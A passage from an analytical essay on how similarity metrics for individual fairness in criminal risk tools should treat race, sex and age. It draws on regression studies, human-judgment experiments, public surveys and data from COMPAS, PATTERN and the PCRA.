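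Leaving out race has little effect on the weight given to age as well. Being ten years older lowers the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 percentage points when race is left out and by 2.6 when it is included. So only about 7% of age's apparent effect stood in for race, and in this city a metric could keep age without its weight reintroducing much of race's effect. Younger Black defendants would still get higher scores on average because they are younger. These figures concern missed court dates rather than new crimes, and the model explains less than 5% of the variation, so they may not apply to other risk tools.

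The last row of the table comes from a second method, which estimates every weight from white defendants and applies it to everyone. With this method, being ten years older lowers the predicted chance by only 1.2 points, less than half as much. The weight on age therefore depends far more on whose data it is estimated from than on the proxy effect. Yang and Dobbie recommend this method where biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' records. But it corrects only the weight on each arrest, not the number of arrests. If a Black defendant's ten arrests reflect only as much offending as a white defendant's five, the method still counts all ten, each at the weight estimated from white defendants.

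The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that the first method fails with machine learning. In Gillis's simulations, an algorithm that selects its own inputs chose race in some training samples and not in others, so there was no stable weight on race to neutralise. Yang and Dobbie reply that the designer can remove race from each input beforehand and give the algorithm only the cleaned inputs. But if the tool also uses cleaned inputs to make its predictions, it would treat a Black and a white defendant of the same age differently. Cleaning age would mean measuring it from the average age of the defendant's racial group. In the New York data, a Black 20-year-old is 11.1 years below his group's average, while a white 20-year-old is 14.0 years below his, so the two would no longer be at distance zero.

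To build a metric that leaves out race but includes sex, the designer would put both in the regression and neutralise only race. Yang and Dobbie describe how to neutralise sex too, but their sample contains only men, so it can't show how either version would affect women.

### Asking people who is similar

The methods so far learn from outcomes or from groups that the designer has chosen. Another approach is to ask people directly. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a human "fairness arbiter" who knows the field and has no explicit biases. People find it hard to put a number on the distance between two defendants, so the arbiter mostly answers an easier kind of question: is this person more like the second or the third? The answers rank everyone by distance from one representative person r. The arbiter then gives actual distances for a few people, and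 the algorithm fills in the rest. For any two people u and v, it uses

d_r(u, v) = |d(r, u) − d(r, v)|.

If u is 0.10 from r and v is 0.25 from r, the estimated distance between u and v is 0.15. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is between 0.15 and 0.35. Any error is therefore an underestimate, which only makes the fairness condition stricter. Ilvento does not address what to do when arbiters rank people differently.

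Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, avoid learning the metric at all. A panel gives distances for a random sample of pairs, and the tool has to satisfy the fairness condition on average within each of many sets of pairs S:

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ.

Here f is the score and τ is a small tolerance. One set could contain pairs of people who differ only in race, for whom the average distance is zero. With a tolerance of 0.01, at most 10% of the pairs in that set could have scores that differ by 0.10 or more. The number of judgments the panel has to make grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles the number of judgments. The sets must be fairly specific. If the only set compared all Black defendants with all white defendants, a tool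 could pass while rating low-risk Black defendants above high-risk white ones.

Few of these methods have been tested with real people judging defendants. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgments about recidivism risk and fitted several kinds of metric to them. The metrics predicted people's ratings about equally well, but differed in how well they matched new answers to three-person comparisons. Two metrics can therefore perform equally well on one kind of question and still differ in which people they treat as similar.

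### The Bradley–Terry method

The newest method for learning from three-person comparisons, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allows for mistakes in people's answers, which Ilvento's does not. It assumes that the chance of someone saying that i is more like j than like k is

exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distance to j is 1 and to k is 3, people choose j 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, they choose at random.

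An ordinary step-by-step search for the matrix K behind the answers could get stuck far from the right one, so the algorithm first finds a good starting point. It uses the answers to rank pairs of people by estimated distance, with a random walk that visits distant pairs more often, and recovers a rough estimate of K from this ranking. It then improves K in small steps, each of which makes the observed answers more likely. Under some assumptions about the data, the error shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people and steps grow.

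The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial data and on real data about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. In each case they generated a random "true" metric, simulated people's answers from it, and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. The estimates quickly came close to the true metric. The researchers then trained a neural network with Yurochkin and Sun's method, using the estimated metric, and measured how much worse its predictions became for similar people. The results differed by less than 1% when they measured similarity with the true metric instead of the estimated one.

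No human answered any of these questions, so the tests show only that the algorithm works if people answer as the formula assumes. The number of questions is also a problem. The artificial datasets had 120 people, which allows about 1.7 million ordered comparisons, and the simulation used about half of them, or 840,000. At five seconds each, a person would need more than a thousand hours to answer that many. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but an agency would need to know how many.

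*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that experts have judged only a few pairs, and uses a second model to guess which other pairs are similar. The method applies to people in a network, such as users of a website, and alternates between training the main model on the pairs known so far and adding the new pairs most likely to be similar, along with a few random ones. This saves expert time, but it would spread an expert's biased judgment to people the expert never saw. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) still cites Ilvento, and Mukherjee and colleagues, for how to specify a metric, which suggests that the basic options have changed little.

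Nobody seems to have published a test of a learned metric without race on a language model that makes decisions about people. The Bradley–Terry paper proposes, as future work, using its algorithm to tune AI models to human feedback. Such a test would be harder than one on a risk tool, because text has no race column to delete, and names, addresses and ways of writing can indicate race. The toxic comment experiment, which took its features from the language model BERT, handled a simple version of this problem by swapping words from a fixed list.

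### Biases that arbiters share

Fleisher's warning about explicitly or implicitly biased experts applies to any metric learned from people's judgments. Suppose the right distance between two defendants is 0.10, and each arbiter reports 0.10 plus a shared bias of 0.05 plus a random error. As the number of arbiters grows, the random errors cancel out and the average approaches 0.15. Kim and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reported distances are right on average, so it does not hold when arbiters share a bias. The Bradley–Terry method also allows only for random mistakes, and would recover a biased metric as accurately as a fair one.

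Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, which answers only part of the objection. An agency could screen out people who openly say race should count, but implicit bias is harder to detect.

Another reply is to choose the arbiters carefully. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) describes an algorithm that assigns cases to judges. In tests on the COMPAS data, the algorithm could keep decisions fair even when half of the judges were biased against a group, and it worked better when the judges were more diverse. This approach helps if some judges are unbiased or biased in different directions, but it can't correct a bias that they all share, which is the case Fleisher is worried about.

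A designer can also set the weight on race to zero whatever the arbiters say. The metric then can't use race directly, but it can still use race indirectly through other features. If arbiters see race and let it affect their answers, fitting a metric without race makes the weights on arrests and age absorb part of the bias, as the weight on a criminal record does in Yang and Dobbie's regression. Hiding race from the arbiters, as *Elicited Adaptation* does with its cards, prevents this unless they can guess race from the rest of the file.

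Assigning race to the files at random would be more informative. Race would then be unrelated to age and arrests, so their weights could not absorb its effect, and the designer could measure how much race influenced the arbiters before setting its weight to zero. But this would reveal only bias that depends on the race shown. If all the arbiters gave too much weight to arrests because they didn't know how police in the area make them, their answers would be the same whichever race a file showed, and the metric would still disadvantage the group that police arrest more often.

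## What people judge fair when shown race, sex or age

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether seeing a protected attribute influences people's judgments of fairness. They asked 234 people whether it was fair for an AI model to put two defendants with similar records in opposite risk classes. Some participants saw only the records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Votes hardly differed between those who saw these attributes and those who didn't, so the experiment gives little direct support to a metric that leaves out race and includes age and sex.

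### Fourteen pairs from Maryland

The defendants came from the Client Legal Utility Engine, a collection of 4.4 million District Court and 700,000 Circuit Court cases from the Maryland judiciary's search website. Nguyen and colleagues selected about 25,000 people arrested between 2016 and 2018. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether police would rearrest each person for a violent offence within a year.

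They based the high-risk cutoff on a Department of Justice report showing that courts released 62% of felony defendants before trial between 1990 and 2004. They inferred that courts may have seen the other 38% as high risk, and set the cutoff at the 62nd percentile of felony defendants' scores, roughly 0.40. This inference is loose, since some defendants stay in jail because they can't pay bail.

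They then picked 14 pairs of defendants with very similar records and opposite risk classes. Every participant saw the same 14 pairs and four facts about each defendant's record: the class of the current charge, the type of offence, and the numbers of earlier arrests and convictions. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other three also saw one attribute. The two defendants differed in all three attributes (race, sex and age group) in ten of the pairs and matched on all three in the other four.

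The team recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, all of whom lived in the United States and had a bachelor's degree. They earned $3.70 for a task that took a median of 18.5 minutes, and could earn bonuses for explaining their votes and for voting in line with "common sense". The second bonus may have encouraged people to give the answer they thought others would approve of rather than their own, especially on race.

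Nguyen and colleagues used the votes to score similarity functions. They assumed that a good function satisfies this rule:

(two people are highly similar and get different outcomes) ⇒ the outcomes are unfair.

Each "fair" vote breaks the rule, so it adds to the function's "badness" score. If showing race produced significantly more "fair" votes than showing the record alone, the researchers would conclude that the metric should ignore race.

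### The votes

| What participants saw | Participants | Votes | "Fair" votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record only | 61 | 854 | 461 | 54.0% |
| Record and race | 57 | 798 | 446 | 55.9% |
| Record and age group | 60 | 840 | 491 | 58.5% |
| Record and sex | 56 | 784 | 425 | 54.2% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The largest is between the record-only group and the age group. If showing age had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. But the team compared six pairs of groups, and correcting for this raises the figure to 38%. The race and sex groups differ by less than two percentage points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about half the time. The team also found no significant differences using several kinds of regression.

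The votes therefore don't justify including sex in the metric but leaving out race. If we ignored statistical significance and went by the raw percentages, age would be the first attribute to leave out, because it raised the badness score the most.

The record-only group's result is also hard to explain. More than half of its votes called the opposite classes fair, though by the study's logic every such vote counts against a function that uses only the record. Perhaps many participants didn't think the defendants in each pair were so similar. The two in the example differ by one conviction, but the screen also showed that this put them at the 26th and 39th percentiles, which may have made the difference look larger.

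Some participants may also have trusted the AI model, or thought it no worse than a judge. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) could help to separate these reactions, because it asks some participants how fair bail or hiring decisions in their country are now, and asks everyone how fair those decisions would be with the algorithm in use.

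### How to interpret a "fair" vote

The badness score has a deeper problem. Suppose a participant learns that one defendant is 20 and the other 45, and votes "fair" because of the age gap. A metric that counts age would put these two further apart, perhaps so far that they no longer counted as highly similar. The rule would then not apply to them, and the vote would be consistent with this metric, though not with one that ignores age.

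Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless used the same 14 pairs for every group and counted them all as highly similar, whichever attribute they had added. One pair might be a Black man in his forties and a white woman of about 20. If someone who saw their ages voted "fair", the team counted that vote against including age, although it could just as well count in favour. The team says an attribute worsens people's judgment when it produces more "fair" votes, which assumes that "unfair" was the right answer.

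These votes don't support the team's conclusion under either interpretation. If extra "fair" votes count against an attribute, the experiment gave no reason to leave out any of the three, including race, and if they count in its favour, the experiment gave no reason to include any of them.

### What the experiment could have missed

A result that isn't significant can mean that an attribute has no effect or that the study was too small to measure it. A rough calculation from the vote totals gives these 95% confidence intervals for the change in "fair" votes, in percentage points:

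| Attribute shown | Change | If all votes are independent | If one person's votes have a correlation of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | +1.9 | −2.9 to +6.7 | −7.2 to +11.0 |
| Age | +4.5 | −0.3 to +9.2 | −4.5 to +13.4 |
| Sex | +0.2 | −4.6 to +5.1 | −8.9 to +9.4 |

The last column matters because each participant voted 14 times, and some people are readier than others to call a decision fair. The chi-square tests that produced the probabilities above assume that every vote is independent. When votes from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

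1 + (14 − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the factor is 3.6, and the 854 votes in the record-only group carry about as much information as 237 independent ones. Treating votes as independent makes it easier to find a significant difference, so this mistake can't explain why the team found none, but it does make the estimates look more precise than they are. Showing race might have raised the share of "fair" votes by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 7. One of the regressions was a mixed-effects model, which can account for repeated votes.

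The four matched pairs probably also made any effect look smaller, since learning that two defendants are both white gives people no reason to treat them differently. If age changed votes only in the other ten pairs, the average change in those pairs was 6.3 points, compared with 4.5 across all fourteen.

Opposite effects may also have cancelled out. A participant who thinks young people are more dangerous will find the classes fairer when the younger defendant is classed as high-risk, and less fair when the older one is. Averaging over all the pairs can hide these effects, even if age strongly affected every vote. Reporting the votes for each pair, and which defendant was younger, would show whether the effects cancelled out.

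### The written reasons

Participants could explain each vote if they wanted to. Nguyen and colleagues took the explanations that contained the word "race", "sex" or "age" and judged whether the writer had used the attribute to justify the vote or had mentioned it and set it aside. Converted from their percentages, the counts are:

| Attribute | Explanations | "Fair", used it | "Fair", set it aside | "Unfair", used it | "Unfair", set it aside |
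| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Sex | 21 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Age | 66 | 41 | 4 | 11 | 10 |

Most people who wrote about age used it to defend the different classes, usually by saying that a younger person is less mature or has more years ahead in which to commit crimes. Others used age to argue against the classes, pointing out that an older defendant's extra conviction might be 20 years old and that the person had had time to change.

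Participants seem to treat race and sex much alike. In the most common kind of comment on each, they said the attribute should make no difference. Three people used sex to defend different classes and nobody used race, but this is very weak evidence of a difference. If race and sex were equally likely to prompt such a comment, all three would still be about sex 22% of the time. In the heading for these results, the team groups race with sex as attributes that participants often ignore, and contrasts both with age.

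The explanations are also a small, self-selected sample. The 13 on race come from a group that cast 798 votes. Only 60 people saw age, so at least one of them must have written more than one of the 66 explanations about it. A search for "sex" would miss explanations that mention only men and women.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some participants may have learned not to consider race when they judge fairness. If so, the votes on race reflect a rule people already follow, which gives some support to giving race a weight of zero. But participants also set sex aside in 14 of the 21 explanations that mention it. A regulator who followed the explanations would include age and leave out both race and sex. The team's case for including sex therefore depends on its legal and policy arguments, mainly that men are more violent on average.

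The team values age partly because seeing it led people to write more, which the team calls a constructive effect that makes decisions more transparent. That is a reason to show age to a human reviewer, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to include age in a metric, which produces no written explanations.

### Attributes people would let a tool use

At the end of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants which features the model should use as inputs. While 91.5% would use criminal history, only 35.5% would use age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race.

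For *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues put a similar question to 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked whether it was fair to use each of nine features from the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. They asked again, first supposing that the feature made predictions more accurate, then supposing that it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment. The table also includes a survey by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers about tools for pretrial release.

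| Question | Race | Sex | Age | Prior offences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should the model use it? (Nguyen and colleagues) | 6% | 18% | 36% | 92% |
| Is it fair to use? (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | 21% | 26% | 44% | 95% |
| Is it fair if it improves accuracy? | 42% | 55% | 61% | 93% |
| Is it fair if it raises Black people's assessed risk? | 17% | 24% | 32% | 83% |
| Do you prefer a tool that uses it? (Nyarko and colleagues) | 10% | 35% | not asked | not asked |

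(The first figure in the last column is for criminal history in general.)

People consistently accept age most readily and race least, the same order as in the levels of scrutiny. But most people reject all three unless they are told about accuracy. A majority would exclude race and accept both sex and age only when the question assumes better accuracy. This is probably the best survey evidence for the combination that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but it's weak. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points, so true support for using sex could easily be below half.

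The question about Black people's assessed risk matters especially for age, because using age can widen the racial gap in scores. Only 32% of respondents would accept using age if it did this.

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2018 follow-up by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, put similar questions to 200 workers per feature. Race, sex and age were again rated least fair. Answers were similar for men and women and across racial groups, but very conservative workers rated features as fairer than very liberal workers did. Very liberal workers also changed their minds more when a feature increased disparities. A panel's political make-up could therefore affect which features a majority judges fair, even if the order of the attributes stays the same.

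All these questions concern model inputs, and someone can reject an attribute as a model input while accepting it as a metric input. In their legal study, Nguyen and colleagues use a yellow threshold for attributes that should stay out of the model and a red one for attributes that should also stay out of the metric. Age and sex cross only the yellow threshold, because most participants would keep them out of the model but the team thinks the metric may consider them. Race crosses both. A tool that followed this scheme would not use age or sex as inputs, so PATTERN would have to drop both. Including them in the metric would then mainly give the tool more freedom to treat people differently through proxies for age and sex. Nobody asked the people who reject these attributes as inputs whether they would want that, and it's doubtful that they would.

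### The reasons behind the answers

Another 2018 survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues), examined why people accept some features and reject others. It asked 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, such as a defendant's charges, drug use, school record and friends, but not about race, sex or age. Participants also rated each feature on eight properties, including whether it is relevant to the decision, whether people can choose it and whether it causes reoffending.

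A simple statistical model could use a person's ratings on these properties to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether that person would call the feature fair to use. The same model worked for most respondents, which suggests that they reason in similar ways once they agree on the facts. But they often disagreed on the facts, above all on what causes what. Agreement about whether membership of a protected group can cause a feature was below 0.2 for every feature, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

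This matters for race because Nguyen and colleagues' argument from community disadvantage and Hellman's argument from injustice both depend on why an attribute predicts violence. People who share principles but disagree about the cause will probably disagree about the metric too. Evidence about policing and poverty may do more to settle such a disagreement than another vote on fairness.

Whether group membership can cause a feature also did not significantly help predict whether people called the feature fair. Of the survey's Mechanical Turk workers, 94% called it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history. A metric built from such judgments would probably count arrests in full, even where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct.

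### When people learn what blindness can cost

Someone may reject race as an input on principle, or because they expect its use to harm Black defendants. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tried to separate these reasons by surveying a representative sample of 1,009 US adults about tools for pretrial release. They asked half the respondents about race and half about gender.

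Among those who received no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race and 65% preferred one that ignored gender. This group had only 126 people, so each figure comes from about 60. Another group first read a short argument that ignoring race or gender can do harm. The argument about race, much like the case for a race-aware metric, was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations for which they let white men go, so a race-blind tool overstates the risk of a Black defendant with three earlier arrests. The argument about gender was that a gender-blind tool overstates women's risk, because women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime.

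Support for using both attributes rose significantly, and the average answer was no longer distinguishable from no preference. Separate surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found shifts of similar size. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people see blindness largely as a way to protect disadvantaged groups and will reconsider it when it doesn't protect them.

If that is right, the strong opposition to using race that other surveys found supports a weight of zero less than it seems to. A zero weight excludes race even where arrests overstate Black defendants' offending, which is the situation that changed people's minds.

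But respondents read that a race-blind algorithm "discriminates on the basis of race" and saw no argument for blindness. Their average answer was close to no preference because opinion was divided, which doesn't mean that most people now wanted a race-aware tool. When Nyarko and colleagues asked respondents to choose between two reasons for blindness, most chose the principle that it's wrong to categorise people. Only 25% of those who had received no information, and 32% of the others, chose protecting Black defendants or women.

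A third set of respondents saw figures instead of an argument. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the other tool released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants. Support for the second tool grew as it released more of them. But even at 70%, the tool that used race was less popular than among people who had read the passage. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that the examples in the passage were easier to relate to. Respondents may also have cared about accuracy, which was promised in the passage but missing from the figures. Many who chose the race-specific tool after reading the passage wrote that it would predict better, and hardly anyone mentioned releasing more Black defendants. In the 2016 survey, too, acceptance of using race doubled from 21% to 42% when it improved accuracy.

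*Bias is not colour blind* (2025), from the Amsterdam School of Economics, describes a more recent study by Hagai Rabinovitch, Linh Vu and Shaul Shalvi on hiring decisions. People frequently avoided learning candidates' gender or race, although they knew that this would make their decisions more biased and less accurate. The researchers were examining whether people do this to protect their social image. If they do, an official might agree in an anonymous survey that race should inform the metric and still refuse to approve a metric that uses it.

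### How much an attribute should count

Even if a clear majority favors including age, a regulator still can't tell whether a year should count for 0.001 or 0.02. That number is required under the Lipschitz condition, and the design of the Maryland experiment could not have produced it. Under the condition, a model may always put two defendants in opposite classes only if the metric puts them at the maximum distance of 1. Someone who thinks a 25-year gap justifies a difference of 0.25 in the chance of the high-risk label should therefore vote "unfair", and so should someone who thinks age is irrelevant. Participants also saw only the classes, so they couldn't tell whether the scores were 0.39 and 0.41 or much further apart.

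Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran a loan experiment that comes closer to what a regulator would need. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, they described two applicants who each wanted $50,000 and had different loan repayment rates. Participants rated three ways of dividing $50,000 between them: all to the applicant with the higher rate, half to each, or in proportion to their rates. In the first study, 200 people each saw one of four pairs of rates.

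They rated the proportional division as fairer than equal shares for all four pairs. Saxena and colleagues take this as support for a rival definition of fairness, under which people receive money in proportion to merit, over treating similar people similarly. But the proportional division also satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a very simple metric. Let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their repayment rates, and let the difference in treatment be the gap between their shares of the money:

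| Repayment rates | Distance | Gap between proportional shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% and 50% | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 70% and 40% | 0.30 | 0.273 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 100% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.667 |

The gap never exceeds the distance. Equal shares also always satisfy the condition, because it sets no minimum difference, while giving everything to one applicant produces a gap of 1 and always fails. What participants preferred is therefore compatible with individual fairness, but it is not the only option that satisfies the condition.

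Saxena and colleagues also conclude that people saw the applicants as similar enough for equal treatment only when their rates differed by about 5 points. At that gap, participants thought equal shares fairer than giving everything to the better applicant. But the next gap the researchers tested was 30 points, so the limit could lie anywhere in between.

A survey on risk tools could use the same approach with finer steps. Participants would see two defendants of the same sex and with the same criminal record, but with ages 5, 10 or 25 years apart and scores that differ by various amounts. If most people accepted a score difference of up to 0.10 for ten years and 0.25 for 25 years, the weight on age would be 0.01 per year. Half of the participants should see a higher score for the younger defendant and half a higher score for the older one, because people may accept a difference in only one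 direction.

The loan experiment found signs of this for race. In a second study with 1,800 people, Saxena and colleagues added that one applicant was Black and the other white, and varied which of them had the better repayment rate. When the rates were 80 points apart, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the better applicant than to divide it equally, but only if the better applicant was Black. If he was white, they rated the two decisions about the same. At a gap of 30 points, they preferred equal shares to giving everything to the better applicant only if he was white. (A significant result for one race and none for the other doesn't prove that the two differ, so a direct comparison would be stronger evidence.)

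A metric that ignores race, or adds a fixed distance for it, can't reproduce these answers, because it sets the same limit on how differently two applicants can be treated whichever of them is Black. A metric that used race to adjust the repayment rates could reproduce them.

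## What happens when prediction tools omit race and use age or sex

US recidivism tools leave out race and use age, and some also use sex. Their results show how each choice affects predictions. These are choices about model inputs, so the evidence bears only indirectly on the choice of inputs to a similarity metric. It can show how far apart a metric would have to place people for accurate scores to satisfy individual fairness, but not whether it should place them that far apart.

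### How four tools use age and sex

| Tool | Race | Age | Sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | No | Yes | Disputed |
| PATTERN | No | Yes | Separate scales for men and women |
| Public Safety Assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) | No | Yes | No |

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, an article in Harvard Data Science Review, discusses a published formula for COMPAS's violent recidivism score:

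score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocation and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance).

Each w is a weight. Age comes in twice, and there is no term for race or sex. The article asks whether the real calculation first transforms the two ages in some undisclosed way, in which case a year might count for more at 20 than at 50. Sex may still affect the final score if COMPAS ranks people within their own sex, which the parties in *Loomis* disputed. (A 2018 study put the number of inputs at 137. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the owner of COMPAS replied that most of these describe a person's needs and don't go into the risk score.)

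The Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed for pretrial decisions, uses age, the current charge and criminal history. On its scale for new criminal activity, a defendant aged 22 or younger gets 2 points for age, out of a possible total of 13, and a defendant aged 23 gets none. Individual fairness rules out this kind of sharp cutoff if the similarity metric treats people close in age as similar.

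Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide who needs the most supervision and services. It gives up to 2 of its 18 points for being young. PATTERN gives age much more weight. On its general scale for men, age can add up to 35 points, and high risk starts at 55.

PATTERN's results offer a rough estimate of how much distance a year of age would need. The male prisoner in the earlier example scored 55 at age 25 and 34 at age 45. For a man whose score does not change in prison, the National Institute of Justice review gives coefficients that imply

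odds of reoffending within three years = 0.13 × 1.05^score.

This gives a chance of 66% at age 25 and 41% at age 45. A tool that reported these chances would need a distance of about 0.25 between the two ages, or 0.0125 per year. It would fail under the example weight of 0.01, which allows a difference of only 0.20. The published coefficients are rounded, so the true figure could be slightly higher or lower.

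A tool can also include age but give it too little weight. A study of the PCRA, summarised by Palo Alto University, found that the tool overestimates older people's recidivism and underestimates younger people's, even though youth adds points. Older people have had more time to build up a record, which may partly offset those points.

### Women's risk on a scale that ignores sex

The PCRA also provides the best evidence that leaving out sex has a downside. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied 14,310 federal offenders, and Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* quotes their main results. The score predicted arrests strongly for both sexes, but the same score meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Among people with 10 to 12 points, which the PCRA treats as moderate risk, 37% of women and 52% of men reoffended. At a given score, men were 1.53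 times as likely as women to be arrested again for any offense, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested again for a violent one.

New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* reports that women in Broward County were significantly less likely to be rearrested than men with similar characteristics. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports that early tests of COMPAS and the PCRA suggested predictive bias by gender but not by race.

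These results weaken Kokott's suggestion that insurers could replace sex with the facts it stands in for. The PCRA already counts criminal history, employment, substance abuse and social ties for both sexes. Men score slightly higher on average, entirely because they have longer criminal histories. Yet among people with the same moderate score, women's rearrest rate is 15 percentage points lower than men's. Police leniency towards women may explain some of this gap, but because the tool predicts rearrest, it would still overstate women's chance of being rearrested.

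Skeem and colleagues suggest keeping the same questions and interpreting the score differently for each sex. A tool could report 52% for the man and 37% for the woman only if the metric put them at least 0.15 apart. The example weight of 0.10 would correct only part of the error, because a score of 52% for the man would require a score of at least 42% for the woman. A metric that leaves out sex would allow no correction. The one-way limit discussed earlier would be enough, since the correction only lowers women's scores.

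PATTERN shows what can happen when a tool does take sex into account. The table gives the share of people at each level who reoffended within three years of release:

| PATTERN level | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent | Women, violent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
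| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

On the general scales, men and women at the same risk level reoffended at nearly the same rate, except at the highest level. On the violent scales, high-risk women were about as likely to reoffend as medium-risk men. This comparison is uncertain because only 56 women were rated high-risk, 12 of whom reoffended. But it suggests that having separate scales for men and women doesn't guarantee that a label means the same thing for both.

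### Where PATTERN's racial gap comes from

PATTERN does not use race, but Black men still score much higher than white men. The 2024 review, the newest on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page as of January 2026, covers people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. Prisons began using PATTERN only in January 2020, so the review calculates the scores these people would have had. On the general scale, Black men averaged 42.8 points and white men 29.8. PATTERN put 59.1% of Black men and 38.0% of white men at medium or high risk, which would rule out the extra release credits.

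The review publishes how many men of each race fall into each category of each item. Because PATTERN simply adds up points, these figures are enough to divide the 13-point gap among the items:

| Item | Points of the gap | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal history points | 6.6 | 51% |
| Current age | 4.1 | 31% |
| Current violent offence and history of violence | 1.6 | 12% |
| Misconduct in prison | 0.6 | 4% |
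| All other items | 0.2 | 2% |

(The points add up to slightly more than 13 because of rounding.)

Age therefore accounts for almost a third of the gap. As in the earlier Earthmover example, a metric that ignores race can still allow a gap between a younger group and an older one. In this sample, 28.6% of white men and 12.0% of Black men were over 50. If PATTERN dropped its age points and changed nothing else, a gap of about 9 points would remain, most of it from criminal history. Leaving age out of the metric would therefore force a large change in the tool without removing most of the racial difference.

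The same kinds of items produce almost no racial gap among women. Black women averaged 20.5 points on the general scale and white women 20.3. Being younger raised the Black women's average by about 1.2 points, but having fewer criminal history points lowered it by about 1.7. A race-blind tool that uses age and criminal record can therefore produce a large racial gap in one population and hardly any in another.

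Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, broke down the racial gap in PCRA scores in a similar way. Black people under federal supervision scored 1.9 points higher than white people on average. The gap fell to 1.1 points when Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap in the matched sample and 73% in the unmatched one. The 73% includes part of the effect of age, because the PCRA counts youth under criminal history. Employment and education accounted for most of the rest of the gap.

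Skeem and Lowenkamp deny that criminal history is a proxy for race. By their definition, it would be a proxy only if race predicted rearrest better than criminal history did and explained the link between criminal history and rearrest. In their data, criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did. This answers the charge that risk assessment is just an indirect way of assessing race. But criminal history is still correlated with race, which is enough to produce a racial gap.

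COMPAS does not use race, but its error rates also differ by race. According to figures in the AI Incident Database, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 40.4% of Black defendants and 25.4% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Human assessors who saw seven facts about each defendant, but not race, had similar error rates of 37.1% for Black defendants and 27.2% for white defendants. Telling assessors the defendants' race changed neither their accuracy nor the disparity. A model that used only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

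### The same score with different rates of reoffending

A gap in average scores does not show that a tool is wrong, since the groups may really differ in how often they reoffend. Calibration is a more direct test. This table shows how much more or less often each group reoffended than white people of the same sex with the same PATTERN score:

| Group | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
| --- | --- | --- |
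| Black men | 6.6 points less | 4.9 points more |
| Hispanic men | 4.3 points less | 1.3 points more |
| Native American men | 12.5 points more | No significant difference |
| Black women | 7.9 points less | 1.6 points more |

PATTERN's general scale overstates the risk of Black men relative to white men, and the error has grown since earlier reviews. The National Institute of Justice calls this kind of disparity its leading concern about PATTERN. Black and white women had almost the same average score, but 26.6% of Black women and 34.2% of white women reoffended within three years, so the scale also overstates the risk of Black women relative to white women.

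PATTERN would still pass the race part of an individual fairness audit, because race is not an input. The calibration results therefore partly support critics who want a race-aware metric. But if the designer adjusted scores to match rearrest rates, Black men's scores would fall on the general scale and rise on the violent one. Someone who wants to correct for biased policing would welcome the lower general scores but probably reject the higher violent scores.

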